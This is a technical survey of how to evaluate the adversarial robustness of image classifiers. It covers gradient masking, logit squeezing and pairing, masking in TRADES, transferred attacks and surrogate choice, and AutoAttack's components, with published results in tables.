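Large logits can produce a zero gradient even in a model with no defence. In *Busting the Paper Ballot*, Mahmood, Verma and colleagues (2025) trained undefended classifiers to decide whether a voter had filled in a bubble on a scanned ballot. The gradient was zero for one image with logits of 49.2 and −48.6, a lead of 97.8, but nonzero for a similar image with logits of 18.5 and −18.1.

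The task is easy, so the networks became extremely confident. A 20-layer ResNet trained only on clearly blank and clearly filled bubbles had a zero gradient at the first step of PGD on all 1,000 images attacked. The table gives its accuracy under a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size, run once with cross-entropy as the loss and once with the difference between the two logits. The logit difference has a gradient of constant size, which does not vanish as the network becomes confident.

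| Training images | Loss used by the attack | 4/255 | 16/255 | 64/255 | 255/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear bubbles only | Cross-entropy | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| | Logit difference | 100% | 99.5% | 50.0% | 0% |
| Ambiguous marks included | Cross-entropy | 16.8% | 64.7% | 64.5% | 64.4% |
| | Logit difference | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

With a budget of 255/255, the attacker can replace the image with any other image, so 100% accuracy means the attack failed. At 4/255, the network trained on clear bubbles also scores 100% when the attack uses the stronger loss. So a zero gradient is a reason to distrust a score, but the score may still be right.

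For networks with more classes, Croce and Hein, who introduced AutoAttack, divide the logit difference by the gap between the highest and third-highest logits. Mahmood and colleagues explain that they do this to make the loss independent of scale. Multiplying every logit by 100 multiplies both the numerator and the denominator by 100, so the loss stays the same. For the same reason, a simple way to test an ordinary PGD result is to divide the logits by a constant before computing the loss and run the attack again. The division doesn't change any predictions, so any fall in accuracy comes from a better attack.

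### Which way does weight decay push?

Weight decay shrinks the logits in a network without normalisation, so it should make this kind of masking less likely. This is an inference from the arithmetic, and nobody cited here has measured it.

Suppose a four-layer ReLU network without biases gives the correct class a logit lead of 120. The wrong class then has probability 8 × 10⁻⁵³, which rounds to zero in 32-bit arithmetic. Multiplying every layer's weights by 0.9 reduces the lead to 79 and raises the probability to 6 × 10⁻³⁵, which a 32-bit number can represent. The network makes the same predictions as before, but PGD now has a nonzero gradient to use. Accuracy under PGD could therefore fall, and a tester might conclude that smaller weights had made the network less robust. Comparing networks with and without weight decay under PGD would, in this case, understate the benefit of decay.

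This probably doesn't affect the small CIFAR-10 networks of Galloway and colleagues, where decay usually added 3 to 6 points under PGD. They trained both copies with label smoothing, which sets the target probability for the correct class slightly below 1 and so discourages very large logits. They also raised the attack budget to 128/255, by which point their networks did no better than chance.

Some results from larger networks don't fit the idea that more regularisation gives PGD better gradients. At 200 epochs on CIFAR-100, Ghiasi and colleagues' adaptive decay gained almost twice as much under PGD as under AutoAttack, though on CIFAR-10 the two gains were about equal. This shows that a change to the weight penalty can widen the difference between the two attacks, but it doesn't prove masking. Logit scale can't be the whole explanation, especially as these networks have batch normalisation.

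### Logit pairing and logit squeezing

Galloway and colleagues describe weight decay as a close relative of logit squeezing, because both shrink the logits. Logit squeezing penalises them directly. It comes from Kannan, Kurakin and Goodfellow (2018), in *Adversarial Logit Pairing*, who also proposed making the logits of two images similar. In adversarial logit pairing the two images are an original and its attacked copy, and the training objective is

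$$L(\theta,x,y)+\lambda\,D\big(f(x),f(x+\delta)\big)$$

where f gives the logits, D measures the distance between them, and δ is the perturbation found by the attack. Clean logit pairing uses two unaltered images instead, so it needs no attacks during training.

Kannan and colleagues reported that adversarial logit pairing raised ImageNet accuracy from 1.5% to 27.9% under targeted PGD attacks, in which the attacker tries to make the network output one particular wrong label. This is harder than causing any wrong label, so resisting targeted attacks is weaker evidence of robustness than resisting untargeted ones.

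Engstrom, Ilyas and Athalye (2018), in *Evaluating and Understanding the Robustness of Adversarial Logit Pairing*, tested the models that Kannan and colleagues had released. Increasing PGD from the default 20 steps to 100 lowered accuracy considerably. With up to 1,000 steps, accuracy fell to 0.6%, and the network output the attacker's chosen label 98.6% of the time. When any wrong label counted as a successful attack, accuracy was 0.1%. Plots of the loss showed a bumpier surface around some images than in an undefended network, so PGD needed more steps, but it still succeeded.

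Kannan and colleagues acknowledged this result but said the figures in their paper came from other models, which they had not released. The 27.9% and the 0.6% were therefore measured on different networks.

In *Logit Pairing Methods Can Fool Gradient-Based Attacks*, Mosbach, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2018) avoided that problem by training their own models and attacking each one with weak and strong settings. The budgets were 76.5/255 on MNIST and 16/255 on CIFAR-10. Each score is based on 1,000 test images. The default attack took 40 steps on MNIST and 10 on CIFAR-10. The longer attack took larger steps, 200 on MNIST and 400 on CIFAR-10. The last column adds random restarts, 10,000 on MNIST and 100 on CIFAR-10.

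| Dataset and training | Default PGD | More and larger steps | With restarts too |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, logit squeezing | 70.6% | 39.0% | 5.0% |
| MNIST, clean logit pairing | 62.4% | 29.1% | 4.1% |
| MNIST, adversarial training | 95.2% | 92.7% | 88.0% |
| MNIST, adversarial training with adversarial pairing | 96.6% | 93.8% | 85.7% |
| CIFAR-10, logit squeezing | 27.0% | 7.0% | 1.7% |
| CIFAR-10, clean logit pairing | 2.8% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
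| CIFAR-10, adversarial training | 16.0% | 7.6% | 6.7% |
| CIFAR-10, adversarial training with adversarial pairing | 19.0% | 8.1% | 6.4% |

On CIFAR-10, logit squeezing scores 27.0% under default PGD, compared with 16.0% for adversarial training, but it does much worse than adversarial training under the strongest attack. Adding adversarial pairing to adversarial training seems to gain 3 points on CIFAR-10 and 1.4 on MNIST, but the stronger attack removes the gain on both datasets. The final difference of 0.3 points on CIFAR-10 corresponds to only three images.

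Pairing did better when half of each training batch was unaltered images. With this mix, it raised CIFAR-10 accuracy from 18.6% to 21.8% under the default attack and from 7.3% to 10.5% under the strongest one, a gain of 3.2 points in both cases. Mosbach and colleagues concluded that adversarial pairing may provide some robustness, though much less than its inventors had claimed. They couldn't rule out that an even stronger attack would remove the remaining robustness.

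All these drops in accuracy came from better PGD settings, with the loss function unchanged. Mosbach and colleagues also tried SPSA, an attack that estimates the gradient from the loss at nearby points, but with one restart the logit squeezing model still scored 54.1% on MNIST. Estimating the gradient helps little when the true gradient leads to a poor local maximum.

Restarts help PGD because some starting points lead to higher maxima of the loss. Mosbach and colleagues ran PGD from 10,000 random starts on individual images against an MNIST network trained with clean logit pairing. For some images, only a few starts reached a loss high enough to guarantee an error.

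Logit squeezing therefore masked gradients even though it made the logits smaller. This may be because it controls the logits only at the training images, or at noisy copies of them, and the loss can still be bumpy between those points. An L2 penalty in a network without normalisation limits how steeply the logits can change at any input, so it seems less likely to create such bumps. Both explanations are inferences, and the second doesn't apply to layers with batch normalisation.

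### Masking in TRADES

The penalty in TRADES resembles adversarial logit pairing, but it compares class probabilities instead of logits. The objective is

$$L\big(f(x),y\big)+\beta\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon}\mathrm{KL}\big(f(x),f(x+\delta)\big)$$

where KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far apart the two sets of class probabilities are, and β sets the weight of this term. Li, Liang and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Overestimation and Instability in TRADES*, trained 18-layer ResNets this way on CIFAR-100 at 8/255. These two runs had identical settings (β = 3) and differed only in their random seed.

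| Run | Clean | 10-step PGD | AutoAttack | Square Attack alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 53.6% | 24.4% | 20.3% | 24.3% |
| Masked | 55.9% | 28.7% | 10.4% | 12.2% |

The masked run does better than the ordinary run on clean accuracy and PGD, but it is only about half as accurate under AutoAttack. Most of the difference comes from Square Attack, one of AutoAttack's four attacks, which uses random search instead of gradients.

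Li and colleagues repeated the training ten times for each of several settings. They counted a run as masked if its accuracy under PGD was at least 8 points higher than under Square Attack.

| β | Batches of 128 images | Batches of 256 | Batches of 512 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 of 10 masked | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| 3 | 10 of 10 | 7 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| 6 | 1 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 |

The learning rate here was a constant 0.1. Reducing it to 0.01 eliminated the masking at β = 3 with batches of 128, but not at β = 1. Masking was rarer on CIFAR-10, where it appeared in one of six runs at β = 1 and in none at higher values. When the learning rate was cut during training, as is more usual, CIFAR-100 networks still averaged 28.8% under PGD and 4.8% under AutoAttack at β = 1, but no run was masked at β = 3 or 6. TRADES is therefore unreliable only under some settings, and a reader can't assume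 that a PGD score for it is sound without knowing them.

All these runs used weight decay of 0.0005, so the usual penalty does not prevent masking. Adversarial weight perturbation (AWP) didn't prevent it either. All ten AWP runs with β = 3 and batches of 256 were masked. They averaged 31.8% under PGD and 16.2% under AutoAttack, compared with 24.4% and 20.1% for ordinary runs without AWP. A paper that used only PGD would have reported a gain of 7.4 points for a regulariser that made these networks 3.9 points worse under AutoAttack. The gains that Jin and colleagues reported for TRADES with AWP are more reliable because they were measured under AutoAttack.

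The masking seems to come from the attack that TRADES uses during training. This attack searches for perturbations that change the network's outputs, and training can lower the loss by making the attack fail. When Li and colleagues replaced it with ordinary PGD, which maximises the loss on the correct label, the masking almost disappeared, though clean accuracy fell by about 3 points. In one masked run, accuracy on attacked training images rose above clean training accuracy for a few epochs, so the perturbations were helping the network classify those images correctly.

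To detect masking during training, Li and colleagues measured how far PGD was from a peak when it stopped. With g for the gradient at the final attacked image x′, the measure is

$$\varepsilon\|g\|_1-\langle x'-x,\,g\rangle$$

This is the further rise in loss, estimated from the gradient, if the attacker moves every pixel to the end of its range that gives the higher loss. Suppose ε = 8, the gradient at two pixels is (0.5, −0.25), and PGD has moved both by +8. The measure is 8 × 0.75 − (4 − 2) = 4, because the second pixel is at the wrong end of its range. If PGD had moved that pixel by −8 instead, the measure would be zero.

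In the masked run, the measure jumped at epoch 102, while accuracy under PGD hardly changed. Adding random noise to the first ten batches of the next epoch brought the measure back to normal. Networks trained with this correction averaged 24.5% accuracy under PGD and 20.0% under AutoAttack, almost the same as ordinary runs. However, the measure is also zero whenever the gradient is zero, so it can detect a bumpy loss surface but not the vanishing gradients of the ballot classifiers.

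Masking also interferes with early stopping. Because masking raises PGD accuracy, keeping the checkpoint with the highest PGD accuracy tends to select a masked one.

### Warning signs

One sign that PGD is failing is that single-step FGSM finds more adversarial examples at the same budget. Both attacks search the same region, so taking more steps should not make PGD weaker. The tester should first check the step size, because ten steps of 0.5/255 cover only 5/255, however good the gradients are.

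If FGSM and PGD are about equally strong against a model, there may be nothing wrong. Galloway and colleagues found that extra attack steps added little against their network with weight decay, which they attributed to the network being close to linear around each image. Networks with catastrophic overfitting show a large advantage for PGD over FGSM, so such a gap is not reassuring in itself.

Accuracy should also fall to zero as the budget becomes very large, a test that Galloway and colleagues credit to Athalye and colleagues (2018). At 128/255, an attack can turn every image the same grey, so true robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 can't be above 10%. At 255/255, it can turn any image into any other, so true robust accuracy is zero unless the network gives every image the same label. A PGD score above these limits means the attack has missed adversarial examples that must exist.

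Accuracy should also never rise as the budget grows, because a larger budget includes every perturbation that a smaller one allows. One of the ballot classifiers, a VGG-16, scored 0% at 64/255 but 45.3% at 255/255 under the cross-entropy attack. Passing this test at large budgets is weaker evidence about small ones, where adversarial examples are rarer and a weak attack can still miss them.

A score that changes with more steps or restarts is another warning, because a network's robust accuracy does not depend on how hard the tester tries. Carlini and colleagues advise against relying on default attack settings, because researchers chose them using older defences and they may suit a new one badly. Some fall is normal, since even plain adversarial training dropped from 16.0% to 6.7% on CIFAR-10 in Mosbach and colleagues' tests. It therefore matters whether the regularised network falls further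 than its baseline.

A stable score is weaker evidence than an unstable one. If the gradient is zero, a thousand steps leave the image where ten did.

The clearest sign that PGD overstated robustness in the TRADES experiments was that a gradient-free attack succeeded more often than PGD. A white-box attack can use everything a gradient-free attack can, plus the gradients, so if it does worse, either the gradients are misleading or the attack is using them badly. Adversarial examples transferred from another network offer a similar check.

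## What do transferred attacks reveal that white-box PGD does not?

A transferred attack doesn't use the gradients of the network under test, so misleading gradients can't stop it. If it succeeds on inputs where white-box PGD failed, then PGD missed adversarial examples, but a failed transfer doesn't show that PGD found them all.

Suppose PGD leaves a network 60% accurate, and examples made on a surrogate with the same perturbation budget leave it 45% accurate. Then at least 15% of the test images have an adversarial example that PGD failed to find. An attacker with full access to the target could also train the surrogate and use the same examples, so a competent white-box attack should do at least as well as a transferred one.

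If the surrogate's examples leave the target 80% accurate instead, the transferred attack is weaker, as expected, but it may still lower the estimate of robust accuracy. The 20% of images on which it succeeds may overlap fully, partly or not at all with the 40% on which PGD succeeds. The share of images that the target classifies correctly under both attacks therefore lies between 40% and 60%. Carlini and colleagues advise testers to look at the images on which only the transferred attack succeeds and find out why the white-box attack failed on them.

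| White-box PGD | Transferred attack | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Fools most images | Fools most images | The network is not robust, and the surrogate shares many of its weaknesses |
| Fools most images | Fools few images | The network is not robust, and the surrogate is a poor substitute for it |
| Fools few images | Fools most images | The network is not robust, and the PGD score is badly wrong |
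| Fools few images | Fools few images | The network may be robust, or PGD may have failed and the surrogate may be a poor substitute |

Some papers that propose defences conclude too much when white-box and transferred attacks both fail. *Adversarial Distributional Training for Robust Deep Learning* (2020) reports higher accuracy under transferred and query-based attacks than under white-box ones, and treats this as verification that the gain is real and not due to gradient masking. *Stylized Adversarial Defense* (2020) includes the same comparison among its checks for masking. Failing this comparison reveals a problem with the defence, but a defence may pass only because the surrogate model was poor.

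### Swapping examples between two networks

Roth and colleagues trained one network without any defence and another with an L2 penalty (0.0002 on MNIST, 0.0005 on CIFAR-10). Neither had adversarial training. They ran 40-step PGD on each network and tested both networks on both sets of examples. In their tables, the rows are targets, the columns are surrogates, and the perturbation budgets are in units of 1/255.

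| Dataset and budget | Plain network, own examples | Plain network, examples from decay network | Decay network, own examples | Decay network, examples from plain network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 32 | 24.7% | 94.2% | 48.3% | 97.7% |
| MNIST, 64 | 0.6% | 30.3% | 0.4% | 80.6% |
| CIFAR-10, 4 | 13.9% | 59.0% | 9.2% | 68.7% |
| CIFAR-10, 8 | 11.2% | 27.7% | 8.0% | 44.5% |

In the first row, the white-box results prove that robust accuracy is at most 24.7% for the plain network and 48.3% for the one with weight decay. Transferred examples have almost no effect on either network, but this shows only that each network was a poor surrogate for the other.

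Weight decay raises white-box accuracy by 23.6 points at a budget of 32, but the gain vanishes at 64. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, it lowers white-box accuracy by 3 points, yet a test that used only the swapped examples would have shown a gain of 17.

The swap also did not reveal that a white-box attack was weak. Elsewhere in the paper, Roth and colleagues report that 10-step PGD on MNIST at 32/255 left the plain network with 44.8% accuracy and the one with decay with 59.8%. If the networks are the same, this shorter attack missed adversarial examples for at least 20% of the images on the plain network and 11% on the other. A transferred attack that leaves accuracy above 94% is far too weak to reveal these misses.

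### Transfer to adversarially trained networks

Mądry and colleagues tested attacks transferred from copies of the target with different random starting weights. The table shows CIFAR-10 accuracy at 8/255 for two targets, a wide ResNet trained with PGD (87.3% clean accuracy) and a narrower ResNet trained with FGSM (87.4%).

| Where the examples come from | PGD-trained target: FGSM | PGD-trained target: 7-step PGD | FGSM-trained target: FGSM | FGSM-trained target: 7-step PGD |
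|---|---|---|---|---|
| The target itself | 56.1% | 50.0% | 90.9% | 0.0% |
| A copy with the same training | 67.0% | 64.2% | 90.7% | 40.3% |
| A copy without adversarial training | 85.6% | 86.0% | 64.2% | 66.3% |

White-box attacks are the strongest against the PGD-trained network, so the transfer results show no sign of gradient masking. Under PGD, the choice of surrogate changes accuracy by 22 points. Examples from the undefended copy lower accuracy by only 1.3 points from its clean level, so a test using only that copy would show almost nothing about how the network holds up under attack.

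For the FGSM-trained network, white-box FGSM gives 90.9% accuracy, but FGSM examples from an undefended copy give 64.2%. The 27-point difference proves that white-box FGSM was failing, but understates how badly, because white-box PGD reduces accuracy to zero.

FGSM examples from a copy with the same FGSM training would not have revealed the problem. They left the target's accuracy at 90.7%, almost the same as FGSM examples made on the target itself, because both networks had learned to make FGSM produce harmless perturbations. PGD examples from the same copy lowered the target's accuracy to 40.3%. For a wider FGSM-trained ResNet, PGD examples from a copy with the same training lowered accuracy to zero.

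### Training on transferred examples

In *Ensemble Adversarial Training* (2017), Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues found the same kind of failure on ImageNet. They tested an Inception v3 network that Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio had trained against a single-step attack with budgets of up to 16/256. This attack resembles FGSM but pushes each image towards the class to which the network assigns the lowest probability.

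The network was 73.4% accurate when the attack used the network's own gradients, but only about 64% accurate on examples transferred from other networks, which showed that the white-box attack had missed errors. It missed them because the loss curved sharply near each image, as in catastrophic overfitting, and not because the gradients had vanished. Their average length was 0.17, compared with 0.10 for an undefended Inception v3. When Tramèr and colleagues added a small random step before computing the gradient, white-box accuracy fell to 35.2%, far below the accuracy on transferred examples.

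In their remedy, ensemble adversarial training, the trainer replaces half of the images in each batch with attacked ones, alternating between attacks on the current network and attacks on fixed networks trained beforehand. The network can't lower its loss on examples from the fixed networks by distorting its own gradients, because those gradients aren't used to make the examples.

The table gives ImageNet accuracies, converted from the error rates that Tramèr and colleagues report. The last column shows accuracy under the strongest transferred attack from networks not used in training.

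| Network and training | Clean | White-box single-step attack | Strongest transferred attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inception v3, no defence | 78.0% | 30.4% | 48.8% |
| Inception v3, ordinary single-step training | 78.0% | 73.4% | 59.2% |
| Inception v3, with two fixed networks | 76.4% | 70.0% | 66.0% |
| Inception v3, with three fixed networks | 75.8% | 56.7% | 66.6% |
| Inception-ResNet v2, ordinary single-step training | 80.2% | 78.6% | 65.5% |
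| Inception-ResNet v2, with two fixed networks | 79.8% | 74.0% | 73.0% |

Ensemble training improved accuracy under the strongest transferred attack by about 7 points for each architecture. Using three fixed networks instead of two improved accuracy little under that attack and lowered it by 13 points under the white-box attack, because fewer of the training examples then came from the network being trained.

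The networks remained weak against stronger white-box attacks. Tramèr and colleagues say that ensemble training left error rates about the same as before under iterative attacks and under the single-step attack with a random start. Inception v3's accuracy under these attacks was roughly 35% to 42%, compared with 66% under transferred attacks. Ensemble training does protect against an attacker who has only a surrogate, but Galloway and colleagues point out that this protection came with worse white-box performance. Training on transferred examples also makes the transfer check less informative, since the tester's surrogates may resemble the ones used in training.

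### How regularisation changes transfer

A weight penalty can affect transfer in two ways, by making the target harder to attack and by making a network a better surrogate. Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018), in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, separated these effects by treating the loss as a straight-line function of the image. Let g be the target's loss gradient with respect to the image, ĝ the surrogate's, and φ the angle between them. An attacker with an L2 budget moves the image by ε in the direction of ĝ, which raises the target's loss by

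$$\Delta L=\varepsilon\,\frac{\hat g\cdot g}{\|\hat g\|_2}=\varepsilon\,\|g\|_2\cos\varphi\;\le\;\varepsilon\,\|g\|_2$$

The right-hand side is the increase in loss from a white-box attack. With g = (3, 4), ĝ = (1, 0) and ε = 0.1, the white-box attack raises the loss by 0.5 and the transferred one by 0.3. Multiplying ĝ by ten doesn't change the transferred increase, because the attack uses only the direction of ĝ. If a penalty on the target halves g, both increases halve, to 0.25 and 0.15.

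In this approximation, a transferred attack can never beat a white-box one. If one does in practice, the gradient at the image must predict the loss poorly elsewhere within the perturbation budget, as it did for the Inception network.

Demontis and colleagues add that a surrogate should have a stable loss surface. If the surface changes a lot when the surrogate trains on a different sample of images, an attack may climb to a peak that exists only for that sample, and the target probably won't have a peak in the same place. Regularisation makes the surface more stable.

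The experiment used MNIST images of 8s and 9s and several types of classifier, each with weak and strong regularisation. The neural networks had two hidden layers of 50 units, with weight decay of either 0 or 0.01. Targets and surrogates trained on separate sets of 5,900 images, and the experiment ran ten times. For every type of classifier that could be attacked with gradients, the strongly regularised version was harder to fool with a white-box attack and was, on average, a better surrogate. Surrogates trained on a fifth of the data worked about as well.

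These were small networks without adversarial training, and the task had only two classes. The result may not carry over to an adversarially trained ResNet, where batch normalisation lets the weights shrink without changing the network's outputs.

Roth and colleagues' swap fits this account. At every budget in their table, the network with decay is both the better surrogate and the harder target for transfer, so attacking each network with the other's examples favours it twice. On MNIST at 64/255, it looks 50 points more robust (80.6% accuracy against 30.3%), even though white-box PGD reduces both networks to less than 1%.

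Attacking both networks with examples from the same third network removes half of this bias. Roth and colleagues' tables include seven other surrogates, trained either on adversarial examples or with gradient penalties. With these, the decay network's advantage ranges from −5 to +10 points on MNIST at 64/255, and from −3 to +2 points on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, compared with 17 in the CIFAR-10 swap. Transferred attacks give little evidence that this amount of weight decay helps in general.

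Adversarial training also changes how useful a network is as a surrogate. Attacks transfer better from surrogates trained on mildly perturbed examples than from ordinary ones, and *A Little Robustness Goes a Long Way* (2021) applied this idea to targeted attacks. *Why Does Little Robustness Help?* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2023) explains the effect as a trade-off between the surrogate's smoothness, which helps an attack find more general perturbations, and the similarity of its gradients to the target's. A little adversarial training makes the surrogate smoother, but a lot can make its gradients too different from the target's.

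Examples from a PGD-trained surrogate were less effective against Roth and colleagues' plain CIFAR-10 network than examples from the network with weight decay. At 8/255, they left the plain network 61.6% accurate, compared with 27.7% for the examples from the weight-decay network. The opposite holds when the target itself has had PGD training, as in Mądry and colleagues' tests, where attacks from the PGD-trained surrogate were much stronger than those from the undefended one.

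### Choosing surrogates

No single surrogate would have been adequate in all these experiments. To check an adversarially trained network with a weight penalty, a tester should have at least these:

- A network with the same architecture, data and training, including the penalty, but a different random seed. Similar networks usually transfer best. *Adversarial Defense by Restricting the Hidden Space of Deep Neural Networks* (2019) also found that transfer weakened when the architectures differed.
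- The same architecture without adversarial training or the penalty. Its examples are often weak against a robust target, but it is unlikely to share a defect that the defence has introduced.
- The same architecture with ordinary PGD training and no added penalty. Against Mądry and colleagues' FGSM-trained network, FGSM examples from a PGD-trained copy were the strongest of those from the three same-sized surrogates, leaving 60.9% accuracy.

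A comparison of networks with and without the penalty should test both on the same full set of examples, including those generated from surrogates of each kind.

It is worth training surrogates from more than one seed. *Who's Afraid of Adversarial Transferability?* (2021) compares two surrogates that differed only in their random weights. The researchers made 10,000 adversarial examples on each and tried them on 100 targets. Both surrogates gave the same result, transfer or no transfer, in 80% to 82% of cases, so the result depended on the seed in almost one case in five. Some of the matches would have occurred by chance.

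The most robust surrogate isn't necessarily the best one. *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025) ranks 68 defended CIFAR-10 networks by their accuracy under white-box AutoAttack and compares that ranking with how well attacks made on them transfer. The correlations ranged from −0.5 to 0.5, depending on the attack, and the paper concludes that a surrogate's robustness is not a significant factor. Robustness may still matter for some attacks, since a correlation of 0.5 isn't negligible. The result doesn't contradict the finding about mild adversarial training, because the comparison covers only networks that already have a defence.

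The attack on the surrogate should use the whole budget and continue after the surrogate's first error, because Demontis and colleagues note that examples a surrogate gets wrong with high confidence transfer better than examples just across its decision boundary. The tester should also try both FGSM and PGD, since either can transfer better. Between two undefended copies of Mądry and colleagues' smaller ResNet, PGD examples reduced accuracy to 6.6% and FGSM examples reduced it to 32.9%, but FGSM was the strongest transferred attack in Tramèr and colleagues' ImageNet tests.

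Carlini and colleagues also recommend making examples that fool several surrogates at once, which they describe as more effective, but Tramèr and colleagues found no such advantage when they attacked three networks together. The tester therefore still needs to attack each surrogate separately, and can pool the results image by image with those of the white-box attacks. *TRS* (2021), which proposes a defence made of several networks, gives a practical model. It runs 50-step PGD on each surrogate from three random starts with two loss functions, making 18 attempts per image, which implies three surrogates.

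## Does the gain survive other attacks, larger budgets and other norms?

How well a transferred attack works depends on its surrogate. A tester who has the network's weights can also attack the network directly, using several methods that fail for different reasons, and count an image as robust only if every attack on it fails.

### FGSM, BIM and PGD are one family

A network's scores under FGSM, BIM and PGD are not independent evidence of robustness, because the attacks differ only in their steps and starting point. With the usual cross-entropy loss, all three follow the sign of the same kind of gradient, so a zero or misleading gradient can make them all fail.

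Cross-entropy also has a flaw that accurate gradients would not fix. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, call a loss consistent if higher values always mean a stronger attack. Cross-entropy is not consistent when there are more than two classes. Suppose a ten-class network gives the correct class a probability of 0.45 and a wrong class 0.55 at one point within the budget. It misclassifies the image, with a loss of 0.80. At another point, it gives the correct class 0.15 and each of the nine wrong classes about 0.094, so it classifies the image correctly even though the loss is 1.90. An attack that maximises cross-entropy ranks the second point higher, and if it reports only its final image, it can pass through an adversarial example without recording it.

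The fixed step size is another shared weakness. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, compared the effects of step size and loss on 43 models trained for L∞ robustness. Under the best fixed-step version of PGD, the models' average accuracy was 54.8% with cross-entropy and 50.5% with the difference-of-logits ratio (DLR), their scale-independent loss. Under their version of PGD, which adjusts its step size, it was 54.0% and 48.5%. Changing the loss therefore lowered accuracy more than changing the step size did.

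### AutoAttack's four parts

AutoAttack begins with Auto-PGD (APGD) on the cross-entropy loss, which guards against a badly chosen step size. The first steps have size 2ε, enough to cross the whole allowed range. In a run of 100 steps, the attack checks its progress after steps 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. It halves the step size if fewer than three quarters of the steps since the last check raised the loss, or if the step size was not halved at the last check and the best loss has not improved since. After halving, it restarts from the point with the highest loss so far. With ε = 8/255, the step size starts at 16/255 and drops to 8/255 if fewer than 17 of the first 22 steps raised the loss.

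The second part is APGD with a targeted version of the DLR loss. For a target class t and correct class y, the attack maximises

$$-\frac{z_y-z_t}{z_{(1)}-\tfrac12\big(z_{(3)}+z_{(4)}\big)}$$

where z₍ₖ₎ is the k-th largest logit. If the four largest logits are 6, 4, 3 and 1 and the correct class has the 6, the loss is −2/4 = −0.5 when the target is the second class and −3/4 = −0.75 when it is the third. Like the untargeted version, this loss doesn't depend on the scale of the logits.

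Targeted APGD runs once for each of nine target classes, which on CIFAR-10 means every wrong class. An untargeted attack moves the input towards whichever wrong class currently scores highest, and can fail even when moving towards a different class would succeed. Against one CIFAR-10 defence, accuracy was 48.4% under untargeted APGD with five restarts and 35.9% under targeted APGD, both using the DLR loss.

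FAB, the third part, looks for the smallest perturbation that causes an error, and the tester then checks whether that perturbation fits the budget. It uses the gradients of the logits to approximate the boundary between the correct class and a target class as flat near the current image. Because it doesn't maximise a loss, it can succeed where the loss gradient has vanished.

Square Attack doesn't use gradients. It tries random changes, keeps those that help, and stops after 5,000 queries to the network. It is usually the weakest of the four attacks on CIFAR-10, but it still works when the gradients give no useful direction.

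### Fifty published defences, tested again

Croce and Hein ran these attacks on 49 models without random components. For 48 of them, accuracy was lower than the original paper had reported, by more than 10 points for 13 models and more than 30 for 8. For the other model, accuracy under AutoAttack was 0.03 points higher than the reported figure, which came from PGD with 180 restarts. Nine models with random components also scored lower than reported, seven of them by more than 10 points.

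The table gives accuracies for six of the CIFAR-10 models at 8/255 or just under. The first two used standard adversarial training. The next three come from papers by Atzmon et al., Pang et al. and Chan et al. The last uses k-winners-take-all, a layer that keeps only its k largest outputs and sets the rest to zero.

| Model | Clean | APGD, cross-entropy | APGD, targeted DLR | FAB | Square | All four | Reported |
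|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mądry and colleagues | 87.1% | 44.8% | 44.3% | 44.8% | 53.1% | 44.0% | 47.0% |
| Rice and colleagues | 85.3% | 57.0% | 53.4% | 53.8% | 61.4% | 53.4% | 58.0% |
| Atzmon | 81.3% | 79.7% | 41.2% | 40.7% | 48.0% | 40.2% | 43.2% |
| Pang | 93.5% | 89.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 35.8% | 0.0% | 31.4% |
| Chan | 93.8% | 2.1% | 0.5% | 58.1% | 71.4% | 0.3% | 15.5% |
| k-winners-take-all | 79.3% | 40.0% | 32.3% | 79.3% | 20.4% | 18.5% | 52.4% |

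The three gradient-based attacks give similar results on the first two models, but at least one attack fails badly on each of the others. Cross-entropy APGD barely lowers the Atzmon model's accuracy because the model's gradients are almost all zero. Croce and Hein showed that dividing the logits by a constant made ordinary PGD effective again. FAB finds no adversarial examples for the k-winners-take-all model, where Square Attack does best. Across all 49 models, targeted APGD was never more than 12 points behind the best single attack, while cross-entropy APGD was up to 89 points behind.

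The combined score for k-winners-take-all is 1.9 points below its score under Square Attack alone, because the other attacks succeed on some images where Square Attack fails.

Some gains from regularisation survive AutoAttack. Rice and colleagues' early-stopped network keeps 53.4% accuracy under it, and the only three networks that did better at 8/255 used extra training images or pre-training. Most of Ghiasi and colleagues' gain from adaptive weight decay also survives.

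### Where AutoAttack falls short

Croce and Hein present AutoAttack as a minimum test for a new defence. With the cross-entropy loss, at least one fixed-step version of PGD beat APGD on 11 of the 43 models. These were mainly models with masked gradients, for which the largest fixed step, 2ε, worked best. A tester who suspects masking should therefore also run PGD with large steps and many restarts.

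The DLR loss has its own weakness because it depends on the difference between two logits. If one logit's gradient is much larger than the other's, the attack follows the larger gradient and almost ignores the smaller one. For example, if a pixel's effect is +0.01 on the wrong logit and +1 on the correct one, the correct logit determines the sign of the difference. Antoniou, Georgiou and Potamianos (2022) point out in *Alternating Objectives Generates Stronger PGD-Based Adversarial Attacks* that cross-entropy and the Carlini–Wagner loss can suffer from the same imbalance. They switch losses partway through the attack, which beat PGD with any single loss on all 25 robust models they tested. Talluri (2026) reports in *AUTO-ART* that an attack designed around this imbalance outperformed AutoAttack on 16 of 20 defended models.

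No fixed set of attacks can anticipate every defence. A tester designs an adaptive attack for a particular defence, after reading its paper and code for likely weak points. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues substantially lowered the accuracy of all 13 defences they chose from leading conferences, although almost all the original papers had included adaptive attacks. A common mistake was to reuse an attack designed for an earlier defence. The successful attacks were usually simpler than those in the original papers and stayed close to plain gradient descent on a well-chosen loss.

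Many papers claimed that their method plus adversarial training was stronger than either alone, but Tramèr and colleagues found that many of these combinations were less robust than adversarial training alone. The added component had weakened the attack used in training, so the network learned from poor adversarial examples.

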